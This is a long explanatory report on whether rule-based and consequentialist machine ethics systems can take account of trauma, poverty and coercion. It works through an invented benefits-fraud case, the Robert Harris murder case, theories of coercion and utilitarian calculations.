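# Can rule-based and consequentialist machine ethics represent trauma, poverty and coercion?

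## What is machine ethics, and what does it mean to represent a person's circumstances?

Machine ethics tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of machines. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its work ranges from essays on what a robot ought to do to working programs. *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) treats MedEthEx, from 2007, as a prominent example of the older kind of program. MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas by applying four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy and be just. Most programs in the field either follow rules, as MedEthEx did, or compare the outcomes of the available actions. Critics object that both kinds miss what a person has been through, such as abuse, poverty, threats or a lack of real options. Whether the critics are right depends on what information a system can take in about a person and how it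 uses that information.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, trace the field from science fiction to a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*, in which Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of machine ethics. A workshop in 2004 laid theoretical groundwork, most of it utilitarian, and in 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, which became a reference work. People often confuse machine ethics with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as humans intend. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), distinguish the two mainly by where the values come from, because machine ethicists usually start from a moral theory, while alignment researchers more often start from what people agree on or prefer.

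An artificial moral agent is a system designed to make moral decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme by the philosopher James Moor that sorts agents into four kinds. An assembly-line robot that replaces a worker has an ethical impact but no ethics built into it. An autopilot is implicitly ethical because its engineers designed it for safety. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to reach its decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgments, and so far only humans qualify, partly because they have consciousness and free will. In this report, artificial moral agents are of the explicit kind. Calling a benefits program an artificial moral agent does not imply that it is conscious or that anyone could blame it; Brophy places responsibility for such systems with designers, companies and regulators.

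### The theories, and how programmers build them in

Tolmeijer and colleagues compare three moral theories using an example in which a group of teenagers harasses an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid. Each theory provides a different reason to approve of the woman.

A consequentialist would say she acts well because the man escapes pain and humiliation, which outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure those consequences by total welfare. A consequentialist system therefore ranks actions by how good their expected outcomes are, and the past does not directly affect the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of breaking a promise. For a classic utilitarian, this is wrong because of the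 unhappiness that will follow, and the fact that someone made a promise matters only insofar as it leads to that unhappiness.

A deontologist approves of the woman because she keeps a duty to help people in distress. Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions of deontology hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. A rule-based system permits, forbids or requires actions according to such norms. Many deontologists also consider a person's intentions. In Kant's view, someone who tries to mislead a colleague about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth by mistake has done wrong, even though no harm resulted.

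Virtue ethicists look first at character. The woman's act is good because it is benevolent and brave, the sort of thing a person of good character would do. Besides virtue itself, the central concept in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* is practical wisdom, which means roughly the trained ability to see what matters in a situation and respond well. (Moral particularists doubt that sound judgment needs general principles at all, and would take the subway scene on its own terms.)

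After choosing an ethical theory, designers must still decide how to build it into a machine. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach divided the approaches into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and most of the field still uses this division. In a top-down approach, people write down what they already know about ethics and programmers translate it into instructions. This makes the machine's behaviour predictable, but the programmers can lose or distort something in translation. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled, or from rewards for good behaviour. This avoids the need to state the principles, but no one can be sure which principles the machine has learned or whether they will hold in a case unlike the training cases. Hybrid approaches combine the two. The field also uses "hybrid" for systems that combine two theories, such as a rule-based program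 that compares outcomes when its rules conflict.

The approach and the theory are in principle separate choices, and researchers have built rule-based systems from the bottom up. In practice one tends to pull the other along. Génova and colleagues point out that a bottom-up designer never escapes moral theory, because some view of good behaviour lies behind every decision about what to reward. Rewards also favour one theory in particular. In reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and adjusts to numerical rewards, the designer typically puts numbers on outcomes, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) <br>

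ties this practice to consequentialism, since the numbers make rightness purely a matter of results. The design that the same paper proposes adds a separate unit that reasons about norms.

### What researchers had built by 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and found 49 papers that described a system in enough detail to build it. Their survey appeared in December 2020, and its newest systems date from 2018, so it covers the field before chatbots. The counts below are based on the entries in their classification and total 50 because one 2004 paper presented two programs, one utilitarian and one based on duties.

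| What the system followed | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rules or duties | 15 |
| A mixture of theories | 12 |
| Outcomes | 9 |
| Unclear | 8 |
| Whatever theory the user configures | 4 |
| Particular cases, without general principles | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |

Virtue ethics appears once, in one of the mixtures. Seven of the mixtures combine rules with outcomes in a fixed order of priority, and six of those put rules first. Two philosophers and a computer scientist assigned the labels, which involved some judgment. When the team sent the results to the systems' authors, 12 of the 18 who replied proposed changes, mostly minor. Rules and outcomes have 24 entries between them, while particular cases and virtue ethics have two, and minor corrections could hardly close that gap.

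Only 27% of the systems in the survey processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person first had to turn the situation into logical statements, numbers or some other prepared form. So in about three out of four systems, a person decided which facts were morally relevant before the program ran. This matters more than the previous figure for people in Mara's position, whose case comes below. The survey also found that more than half of the papers reported no test of the system or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios.

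Reinforcement learning grew quickly after that survey. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and listed 12 as deontological, 11 as consequentialist, 4 as virtue-ethical and 13 as taking their values from human experts or evaluators. The consequentialist figure is partly a default, because the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist when it did not mention coding any rules or norms. Many of the test settings were toy worlds. In two papers, the program learned a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counted as unethical. The characters in such a game have no past, so it is hard to learn anything about poverty or coercion from it.

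### Why language models fit none of these classes neatly

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The resulting model can hold a conversation, and chatbots run on such models.

Much of this is bottom-up. Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments, learned from 1.7 million human annotations, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites it as the standard bottom-up example. But some developers also add a top-down element by training their models against a written list of principles. A general chatbot doesn't belong to one ethical theory either. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that present-day AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because training always maximises some score. That stretches the word, since the score measures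 how well the model predicts text or pleases its raters, while a utilitarian cares about the welfare of everyone a decision affects.

Brophy's account of the mismatch is more convincing. The older classes assumed a machine whose rules an inspector could read. A language model's output is probabilistic, its workings are spread over billions of numbers, and it approximates patterns in its data without following rules in any robust sense. It can give a reason for its verdict when asked, but it may construct that reason afterwards, so the reason is poor evidence of how the model reached the verdict.

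Language models, though, accept ordinary prose about complicated lives. Nobody has to convert a frightened person's letter into logical statements before the program can use it.

### Encoding, weighing and noticing

In an invented case, Mara's partner beats her, controls her money and forces her to sign a false claim for housing benefit. The agency that paid the benefit discovers the claim was false, and its automated system must decide whether she has to repay the money and whether she should also pay a penalty. Later, Mara asks a chatbot whether she did wrong.

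Mara's circumstances are the facts about her history and situation: the beatings, the lack of money of her own, and the threat under which she signed. People who ask whether a machine can "represent" such facts may mean any of three things. *Encoding* a circumstance means having a place for it in the input. *Weighing* it means giving it the right moral effect on the decision. *Noticing* it means picking it out, or asking about it, without being prompted.

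Suppose the agency's form has a box for domestic abuse and a caseworker ticks it. The system has encoded the abuse. But if its penalty formula uses only the size of the overpayment and whether a signature was false, the tick doesn't change the penalty, and the system has failed to weigh the abuse. A worse formula would treat trouble at home as a sign that a claimant is unreliable, and so raise Mara's penalty because her partner beats her.

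Programmers could repair the formula so that a tick lowers or cancels the penalty. But suppose nobody ticks the box, and Mara writes in the comments that her partner keeps her bank card and that she was afraid to refuse when he put the form in front of her. A program that reads only the boxes will charge her the full penalty, even though it has a box for abuse and gives a tick the right effect. A tick would also leave out that the abuse was the reason she signed.

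The chatbot accepts anything Mara types, so encoding her circumstances is hardly an obstacle. The difficulty is noticing them, because she may type only that she signed a false benefits claim and wants to know if that was wrong. Victims do not always mention violence first, so the chatbot would need to ask why she signed.

Researchers who test language models use similar divisions. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score five skills separately: identifying morally relevant features, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. The first and last of these both fall under noticing. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls the ability to pick out relevant features "moral sensitivity" and treats it as the foundation of the other skills. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral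 Reasoning?* (2026) adds a step between finding a fact and weighing it, which is recognising what kind of consideration the fact is. A program might extract from Mara's letter that her partner holds the bank card, but classify this as household budgeting rather than possible coercion.

A system can reach the right decision without representing a person's circumstances. Suppose the agency waives penalties for all overpayments below a certain sum, and Mara's falls below it. She pays no penalty, which may well be the right result, but her circumstances played no part in the decision. If the overpayment had been slightly larger, she would have had to pay. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons.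 One practical way to tell them apart is to change only one circumstance and see whether the decision changes as it should.

### Limits of a theory and limits of a program

When the benefits system gets Mara's case wrong, the fault may lie in the moral theory behind it or only in the program. A limit of the theory would remain even if someone applied the theory perfectly, with every relevant fact in hand, whereas a better program for the same theory would remove a limit of the program.

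Suppose the system compares outcomes but counts only the money the agency recovers and the staff time it spends. It leaves out Mara's fear and hunger. This is a limit of the program, since any utilitarian would count them. A perfect utilitarian calculator would include everyone's suffering, but it would still give no direct weight to the fact that her partner forced her to sign, because the coercion is in the past and only its effects can count. If this is a defect, programmers could fix it only by changing the theory.

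The same test works for rule-based systems. A program whose only rule is that anyone who signs a false claim pays a penalty would penalize Mara whatever her reason for signing. Many deontologists would reject that rule because they care so much about intention. The program's failure is therefore evidence about the programmer's choice of rule, but very little evidence about deontology.

A program's outward form does not reveal the ethical theory behind it, so it is easy to blame the wrong theory for a failure. Philosophers distinguish the criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from the decision procedure, which is how someone should choose. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. An agency could adopt fixed penalty rules because it expects them to work out best overall,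 and its program would look just like a deontological one.

Existing systems are also an imperfect guide to the theories they implement. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists working without philosophers may build a faulty version of a theory. They also note that nearly all the consequentialist systems in their survey used act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately by its effect on welfare. Poor results from those systems would therefore be little evidence against other forms of consequentialism. Vishwanath and Slavkovik add that implementations in general often don't fully capture their theories.

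A theory can also be well suited to understanding people but hard to program. Génova and colleagues consider virtue ethics the best approach to understanding human ethics, but they also think it resists translation into rules or calculations. If they are right on both counts, the theory best suited to understanding what happened to Mara is also the hardest to program.

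## Why do abuse, poverty and coercion matter to moral judgment?

Nobody can tell whether a program gives Mara's circumstances the right moral effect without knowing what that effect should be. Her circumstances matter in at least four ways. They change how much a penalty would hurt her, how far she is to blame for the false claim, and whether her signature counts as her own choice. They may also mean that other people owe her something. The word "vulnerable" tends to cover all four effects, but one can occur without the others. If a gunman forces a rich woman to sign a false claim, she deserves no blame, even though the penalty would hardly hurt her.

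Hurt is the simplest to explain. Suppose the agency takes back £40 a month. A claimant with a salary might cancel a subscription, but Mara's partner holds her bank card, so she might skip meals. The agency's letter could do more harm than the deduction if her partner opens it and beats her for getting caught. She would face the same risks if she had invented the claim herself out of greed, because hurt concerns what will happen to her, not what she did. Asking her how she would cope may not show how badly she would be hurt, since people can adjust their wants to long deprivation (philosophers call the result an adaptive preference).

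### Blame and the murderer Robert Harris

Much recent philosophy of blame goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Philosophers had long argued about whether anyone can be responsible if earlier causes determine everything people do. As Michael Smith explains in *Gary Watson*, Strawson instead described how people hold each other responsible. They feel resentment towards someone who harms them, indignation on behalf of others and guilt about their own conduct. These feelings respond to the good or ill will behind an act. In Strawson's example, someone who treads on your hand may hurt you as much by accident as out of contempt, but you would resent it only if they did it out of contempt.

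In his lecture notes *Free Will XI*, Richard Holton describes two kinds of circumstance in which people normally stop resenting a wrongdoer. In the first, the act did not show ill will, because someone pushed the person, or she didn't realise the harm she would cause, or she acted under terrible duress. In the second, the person was scarcely an agent at all, as with a young child or someone with a severe mental illness. Strawson thought it appropriate to take an "objective attitude" towards such people, which means treating them as people to manage or cure. The Open University quotes him on the drawback of this attitude, which is that you can talk to such a person but "you cannot reason with him".

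Mara can plead duress because she signed out of fear of a beating. Her signature therefore shows no contempt for the people who pay for housing benefit. If the sum was small and the beating would have been severe, signing may even have been right, which would give her a justification and not merely an excuse. If her partner had only threatened to sulk, she would have neither. A threat of intermediate severity might reduce her blame without removing it.

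How a terrible childhood should affect moral judgment is much harder to decide. Gary Watson's 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* examines the problem through the case of Robert Alton Harris. In July 1978 Harris and his brother wanted a car for a bank robbery in San Diego. They kidnapped John Mayeski and Michael Baker, both 16 according to the California prison department's *Executed Inmate Summary*. Harris promised not to hurt them, then shot them both dead. Craig Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* recounts that Harris later laughed about the killings and ate a hamburger the boys had bought for lunch.

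Harris's mother went into labour months early after his father attacked her. His father beat him with a bamboo cane, and would load a gun and tell him to run. He had a learning disability and a speech problem, which his family couldn't afford to treat. When he was 14, his mother abandoned him and took his siblings with her. He spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons. While in custody, he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself.

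Learning about this childhood left Watson ambivalent. He still blamed Harris, but the blame no longer felt simple. Pete Wilson, the governor of California, seems to have responded similarly. He refused clemency while expressing great compassion for "Robert Harris the child", and the state executed Harris in 1992.

Neither of the usual pleas explains the change. Nobody forced Harris to shoot, and he knew what he was doing. He also seems to have been an agent in the ordinary sense, since he could plan a complicated crime. Agule takes his taunts and attempts to avoid capture as signs that he also knew how others would see it. Doctors later offered evidence of post-traumatic stress disorder and brain damage, but the record of his mental condition is incomplete.

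Watson considers the idea that blame is a demand addressed to someone who can understand it. On this view, there is no point in blaming a person whom moral demands cannot reach. But Holton points out that whether they can reach Harris depends on what he is like now. They would reach a man with exactly the same character and a happy childhood equally well, yet most people would feel differently about him. Watson also saw a worse problem for Strawson. Wallace reports that he argued Strawson's view has the disturbing result of exempting extremely evil people from responsibility.

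Sceptics about responsibility offer a simpler explanation. Harris's childhood made him what he was, so he wasn't the ultimate source of his crimes. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic, thinks the same is true of everyone, and that cases like Harris's make it easier to see. Watson disagrees, because people who learn about the childhood still blame Harris to some extent, and they need not believe it compelled him to kill. They think "No wonder!", not "It had to be!" Holton reasonably wonders whether this fully answers the sceptic, who could say that the childhood caused the crimes without claiming that it made them inevitable. Still, if causes excuse everyone, it remains unclear why people who go on blaming most wrongdoers should hesitate to blame Harris.

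Watson concludes that people want to see Harris as both a victim and a perpetrator. He also notes the uncomfortable thought that, with a history like Harris's, we might have become just as bad. Agule explains that blame is fitting because Harris did a terrible wrong, and sympathy is fitting because he suffered terribly. These two facts are compatible, but blame inclines people to punish Harris and look for signs of his ill will, while sympathy inclines them to help him and look for signs of his suffering, and it is hard to do both at once.

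This is probably the best explanation of why Harris's history changes people's response without plainly excusing him, since people can feel sympathy for the child without blaming the man less. It leaves open whether he was also less responsible. His childhood may have damaged his ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Another possible reason comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who suggest that children learn to see themselves as answerable for their conduct when adults treat them that way. Harris may never have learned this.

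### The agency objection

Many people think none of this should help Harris. The Seattle Times' *One Killing For Another* (1992) quoted Laura Mankins, who felt no pity for him. She said his brothers and sisters had all been traumatised as children too, and they didn't go around killing. Her point applies beyond one family, since most people with terrible histories never do anything comparable.

Paul Litton's *The "Abuse Excuse" in Capital Sentencing Trials* (2005) discusses a related objection from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that finding the causes of a crime is a job for social science, and that juries undermine the value of self-control when they treat a cause as an excuse. Excusing people can also be insulting, and survivors of abuse have good reason to be wary of an excuse that lowers their standing. Lecture notes from MIT describe a lover who, worn out by quarrelling,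 remembers the other person's terrible childhood and feels relief, but only because the lover has stopped treating the beloved as someone to argue with. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) similarly criticises Strawson's exemptions for taking neurotypical adults as the standard for who counts as responsible.

Differences in their childhoods weaken the comparison between Harris and his siblings. His father never accepted him, and his mother took the other children with her when she left. Litton cites research which found that physical abuse makes later aggression more likely, even after allowing for poverty, other family violence and biological factors. Most abused children could still grow up to harm nobody, but the higher risk suggests that behaving well is harder for some people than for others. Even if a sibling with the same childhood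 had behaved well, that would not show that the difficulty was small.

Difficulty comes in degrees, and so can responsibility. Smith's account of self-control helps explain how. A person who had self-control but failed to use it would have behaved well if things had gone slightly differently, while a person who lacked it would have behaved well only in a very different situation. Many cases are possible between these two, and some philosophers place people like Harris there, as partly responsible.

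Mitigation puts this idea into practice, though courts have struggled to explain it. The US Supreme Court requires states to let defendants in death penalty cases present evidence about their character and background. Courts often tell jurors that such evidence is "extenuating" but isn't an excuse. Litton finds this unhelpful because dictionaries define "extenuating" partly in terms of partial excuses. A 1990 Los Angeles Times column claimed only that knowing Harris's history made it harder to demonise him. That may well be true, but Litton asks why jurors should treat the history as a reason for a lighter sentence. One answer is that the defendant is only partly responsible. Another is that holding someone responsible does not require wanting him to suffer. Watson's examples are Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors about their actions and demanded better, largely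 without malice.

The agency objection has much less force against Mara. In pleading duress, she presents herself as a competent adult who weighed a false signature against a beating and did what many reasonable people would have done. Arguing that years of abuse had left her unable to judge what she was doing would be quite different. If an agency assumed this about every abused claimant, it would waive Mara's penalty but also have a reason to doubt her word the next time she applied.

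### Choice, threats and whether poverty can coerce

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms for most later work on the subject. In his account, as *Coercive Wage Offers* describes it, one person tries to get another to act by proposing to change the consequences of her options. The usual view is that threats coerce and offers do not. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline, the situation she compares it with.

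One possible baseline is what would normally happen, and another is what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal day but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, and "threat" is clearly the better description. Similarly, Mara's partner, who beats her most evenings, might say he'll leave her alone tonight if she signs. Compared with her normal life, he is offering her a benefit, and only a moral baseline shows that he is coercing her.

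What Mara believed also matters. A teaching handout, *Coercion* (2026), points out that a successful bluff coerces its victim even though the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. So the agency would be wrong to reject her plea on the grounds that her partner had never hurt her over a form.

Now suppose that Mara lives alone and nobody threatens her. She is hungry and behind with the rent, and an acquaintance offers her £200 to sign a false claim. This is an offer by Nozick's test, because refusing leaves her no worse off than before. *Coercive Wage Offers* similarly concludes that, on recent theories of coercion, employers do not seem to coerce workers who take a job because they have no alternative. Some philosophers have responded by defending the idea of coercive offers.

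Even if the moral baseline includes a right to enough food, the acquaintance's proposal isn't a threat, because the acquaintance isn't the person who owes Mara food. A housing officer who refused to process a valid claim unless she signed a false one would be threatening her, because he would be withholding something he owed her. Alan Wertheimer's theory explains the difference well. He thinks coercion requires both that the victim has no reasonable alternative and that the proposal wrongs her by violating her rights. Poverty often meets the first condition, but the second requires a person who makes the proposal.

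So poverty alone does not coerce on either account, though it makes people easier to coerce. One could argue that force lies behind poverty even when no employer uses any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion treats the state's enforcement of law as one of the clearest uses of coercion, and if a homeless family moves into an empty flat, the police will soon come. That is a good reason to question the laws that keep the family out, but it doesn't show that the acquaintance with £200 coerced Mara. Nor does the absence of coercion mean that she chose freely in every sense that matters, since, as the handout on Nozick notes, people can be unfree without anyone coercing them. Her lack of options can still reduce her blame.

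Coercion may also matter for one purpose but not another. If Mara's partner threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret unless she signed for a loan, she would have a strong case for cancelling the loan. The same threat would hardly excuse her for injuring a child at his demand.

### Sandy, and what others owe

Mara's partner plainly wronged her. But she may also have stayed because she couldn't afford to leave, and it is hard to say who is to blame for that. Iris Marion Young's *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) examines this kind of situation through an invented example.

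Sandy is a single mother with two children. A developer buys her rundown building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat nearer her job. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. She uses her savings for a down payment on a car so that she can look further away, and after two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that she needs a deposit of three months' rent. She cannot pay it because her savings went on the car, and she now faces homelessness.

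Nobody in the story has broken a rule. Sandy works hard and looks after her children, and her landlord and the agent behave acceptably. Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice, a harm caused by social processes in which many people take part. She denies that it is just bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because the shortage of decent, affordable housing predictably results from how the city's markets and planning work. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, adds that others benefit from the practices that put Sandy in this position, and that no one in a rich society should have such insecure housing.

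Young contrasts this with the liability model, which holds the person who caused a harm responsible for it. That model works well for Mara's partner but fails for Sandy, because nobody can trace her eviction to any particular condominium buyer, and people who cannot find a culprit tend to conclude that the harm was only misfortune. Young proposes what she calls political responsibility, in which people consider their connection to the process that produced the harm, their power to change that process, the privileges they get from it and their interest in changing it.

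Young assumes for the rest of the lecture that Sandy suffers an injustice, though she admits that some readers will deny it. Sandy's blamelessness also helps Young's case. If Sandy had wasted her savings, she would attract less sympathy but face the same rents and two-year wait. Similarly, even if Mara were fully to blame for the false claim, that would not cancel whatever claim she has on others for a safe place to live.

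### What a machine would need to capture

To estimate how much a penalty will hurt Mara, a machine needs information about what money she can spend and whether her partner opens her post, but not about why she signed. Household income would be a misleading measure because her partner controls the money.

To judge an abused woman's choice, a program needs information about what her partner proposed, what she believed he would do and what else she could have done. It also needs a moral standard for what she was entitled to expect, because a program that learned its baseline only from records of her past would classify an evening without violence as a favour.

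To assign blame, the machine needs to connect the abuse to the act. If Mara had made the false claim without her partner's knowledge to pay for a holiday, the beatings would still be a reason for sympathy, but she could not plead duress. A program might reduce every penalty by a fixed percentage for a history of abuse, treating sympathy and blame like a credit and a debit in a bank account. Agule doubts that the two reactions work this way. It would be safer for the program to decide separately what penalty Mara should face and what help she needs.

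What others owe Mara depends largely on facts about other people and institutions, such as local rents, deposits and waiting times for housing, and a record of one claimant contains few of these facts. The machine would also have to recognise an injustice without finding a culprit. If it assumes that every harm has a culprit, it may well blame Mara, because her name is on the form.

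## Can a system that maximises good outcomes take account of hardship and coercion?

Hardship makes outcomes worse, so a system that ranks actions by their outcomes can easily take it into account. Coercion is harder to account for. When Mara is deciding whether to sign the false claim, the beating she fears is one of the outcomes to compare. When the agency later decides whether to penalise her, the threat is in the past, so it is no longer among the outcomes. Even a very simple program can demonstrate this difference.

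### How Jeremy works

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which measures welfare as pleasure minus displeasure.

The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then estimates how the action would feel to that person, on five levels from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and whether the feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the levels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie for first place, it displays them all. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, sets out a fuller version that also asks how long the feeling would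 last:

total net pleasure of an action = the sum, over everyone it affects, of intensity × duration × probability

Say the agency uses the simpler version to choose between penalising Mara and letting her off. The user enters Mara and another claimant, Dev, whom the agency could pay sooner with the penalty money. Dev would very likely be somewhat pleased, which gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Mara would very likely go hungry, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Penalising her therefore scores −0.8. Letting her off changes nothing for either of them and scores 0, so Jeremy advises letting her off. If the penalty were for a claimant with a good salary, the user might enter it as somewhat displeasurable and only somewhat likely to bother him, which gives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The total would then be 0.3, and Jeremy would advise the penalty.

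This calculation includes Mara's poverty through the intensity of her displeasure. It can include her history through the likelihood, because her partner's past violence is a reason to expect more violence when the agency's letter arrives. But the user cannot enter why she signed. For a claimant who lied out of greed but faced the same hunger and danger, the user would enter the same numbers and get the same advice.

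If Mara consults Jeremy before she signs, the threat does count. Refusing would very likely mean a beating, which scores −1.6. Signing would take money out of the housing budget and very likely make Dev wait longer, which scores −0.8. Jeremy advises her to sign because of the threat. A careful user would also enter the other forms her partner might put in front of her once he finds that threats work. The program can therefore represent coercion when the victim is choosing, and its advice amounts to a justification for signing. The coercion is left out of the calculation only later, when someone else has to decide how to respond to what she did.

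Some of Jeremy's faults come from its coarse rating scale rather than from utilitarianism, and any utilitarian would want a finer one. Hunger already gets the lowest rating, so a beating on top of it cannot lower Mara's score. The smallest gain a user can enter is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so nine taxpayers who each have a slim chance of feeling mildly pleased add up to 1.8 and outweigh her.

Luthra objects that the user supplies all the data, so Jeremy is only a calculator and doesn't qualify as an artificial moral agent. Anderson and Anderson's team thought a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, stay impartial and consider every possible action. They added that it would need the same data as a person. In Mara's case, most of the difficulty is getting those data. If the user doesn't know that her partner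 opens her post, Jeremy's calculation will leave out the beating.

### Della Foresta's case for consequentialist machines

Della Foresta (2020) gives the most direct defence of building machines that maximise good outcomes in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*. He is mainly concerned with future machines of general intelligence, and he cites the work on Jeremy as proof that a computer can calculate right action. He also values impartiality, and expects machines to be more reliably impartial than people. His main argument is that a consequentialist machine will always reach a verdict. A machine with several duties may have two that conflict and no way to rank them, and if no human is supervising, it cannot stop and ask for help.

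His example is a crowded motorway. A human-driven car careers towards a self-driving car with five people in it. Braking, accelerating or doing nothing would endanger all five and an unknown number of others. A second self-driving car, with one passenger, is in the next lane. The two self-driving cars communicate, and the second drives off the road so that the first can move over. If the manufacturer had programmed the second car to protect its own passenger, which might sell better, more people would come to harm.

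Della Foresta is right that a single scale always produces a ranking, apart from ties, but somebody has to choose the numbers on the scale. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* points out that a numerical reward already resolves moral conflicts implicitly. The agency's duty to protect public money still conflicts with its duty not to starve Mara. Whoever decided how to weigh a recovered pound against hunger settled that conflict in advance, possibly without noticing it.

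The motorway example also makes impartiality look simpler than it is. The cars count people, with each person counting as one, which may be good enough for a crash that would kill anyone. Counting people is a poor model for a benefits agency, because the same penalty harms some people much more than others, and an impartial utilitarian has to take those differences into account.

### What a £200 debt costs

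Utilitarians can take account of hardship with a standard assumption from economics, that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Equal percentage changes then matter equally, so a rise from £800 to £1,600 a month is worth as much as a rise from £8,000 to £16,000.

If the agency collects a £200 debt out of one month's income, someone on £800 has £600 left and loses ln(800/600), or about 0.288, while someone on £8,000 has £7,800 left and loses ln(8,000/7,800), or about 0.025. The units are arbitrary, but the debt hurts the poorer person about 11 times as much. Because the agency receives £200 in either case, a system using this formula would find a much weaker case for collecting from the poorer debtor, even without a special rule about poverty.

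The formula's result depends on using the right income figure. Say Mara's partner brings home £2,400 a month and allows her £250 of it for food and everything else she needs. If the system uses household income, the loss from the £200 debt is ln(2,400/2,200), or about 0.087. If the £200 comes out of Mara's allowance, the loss is ln(250/50), or about 1.609, which is 18 times as much. Using household income when the money comes from her allowance would therefore distort the result more than ignoring the difference between £800 and £8,000.

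A smooth curve also does not represent sudden disasters. If the person on £800 repays £20 a month for ten months, the losses add up to about 0.253, which is only 12% less than the loss from paying all at once. That difference seems far too small if the single payment means missing the rent and losing the flat. A better program would count the eviction as a separate outcome.

### Giving priority to the worse off

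Some consequentialists think even this gives too little weight to the poor. Prioritarians hold that a benefit of a given size matters more morally the worse off the recipient is. This differs from the claim about logarithms, which is only that a poor person benefits more from the same money. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a consequentialist AI agent's constitution, which allows prioritarian weighting as one way of adding up welfare, alongside totals, averages and measures sensitive to inequality.

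If losses to the poorer debtor get a weight of 2, her loss from the £200 debt counts as 0.575, about 23 times the richer debtor's. The extra weight changes little here, since a utilitarian would already spare her. It matters more when two people would lose equally. Suppose Mara has a neighbour who has as much money to live on and would suffer as much from a deduction, but has had a happy life. A utilitarian has no reason to spare one rather than the other, but a prioritarian who looks at whole lives would spare Mara, because years of beatings have made her life worse.

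Past suffering counts directly on this view, which it cannot do on Bentham's. But this still doesn't account for Mara's plea of duress, because the weight depends on how badly her life has gone. She would get the same weight if nobody had forced her to sign, and her partner would get extra weight too if his childhood was bad enough. A programmer also can't work out from the general idea of priority whether the weight should be 2 or 10.

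### What an average hides

Now suppose the agency requires a physical examination of everyone who claims a sickness benefit. The examination catches illnesses early, which is worth 2 to each claimant. For most people it causes distress of 1, so they gain 1 overall. But 10% of claimants are survivors of abuse, for whom being undressed and touched by a stranger causes distress of 6, so each of them loses 4 overall.

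The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. Examining nobody would give 0, so a system that uses only the average will examine everyone. The average does not show that one claimant in ten is much worse off.

A system that knew who the survivors were could exempt them. They would get 0, everyone else would still get 1, and the average would rise to 0.9. So a utilitarian has a good reason to want the information. The agency could ask claimants whether they have been abused, but the question may be painful. If it leaves each survivor worse off by c and affects nobody else, the average becomes 0.9 − 0.1c. This is better than 0.5 only if c is less than 4.

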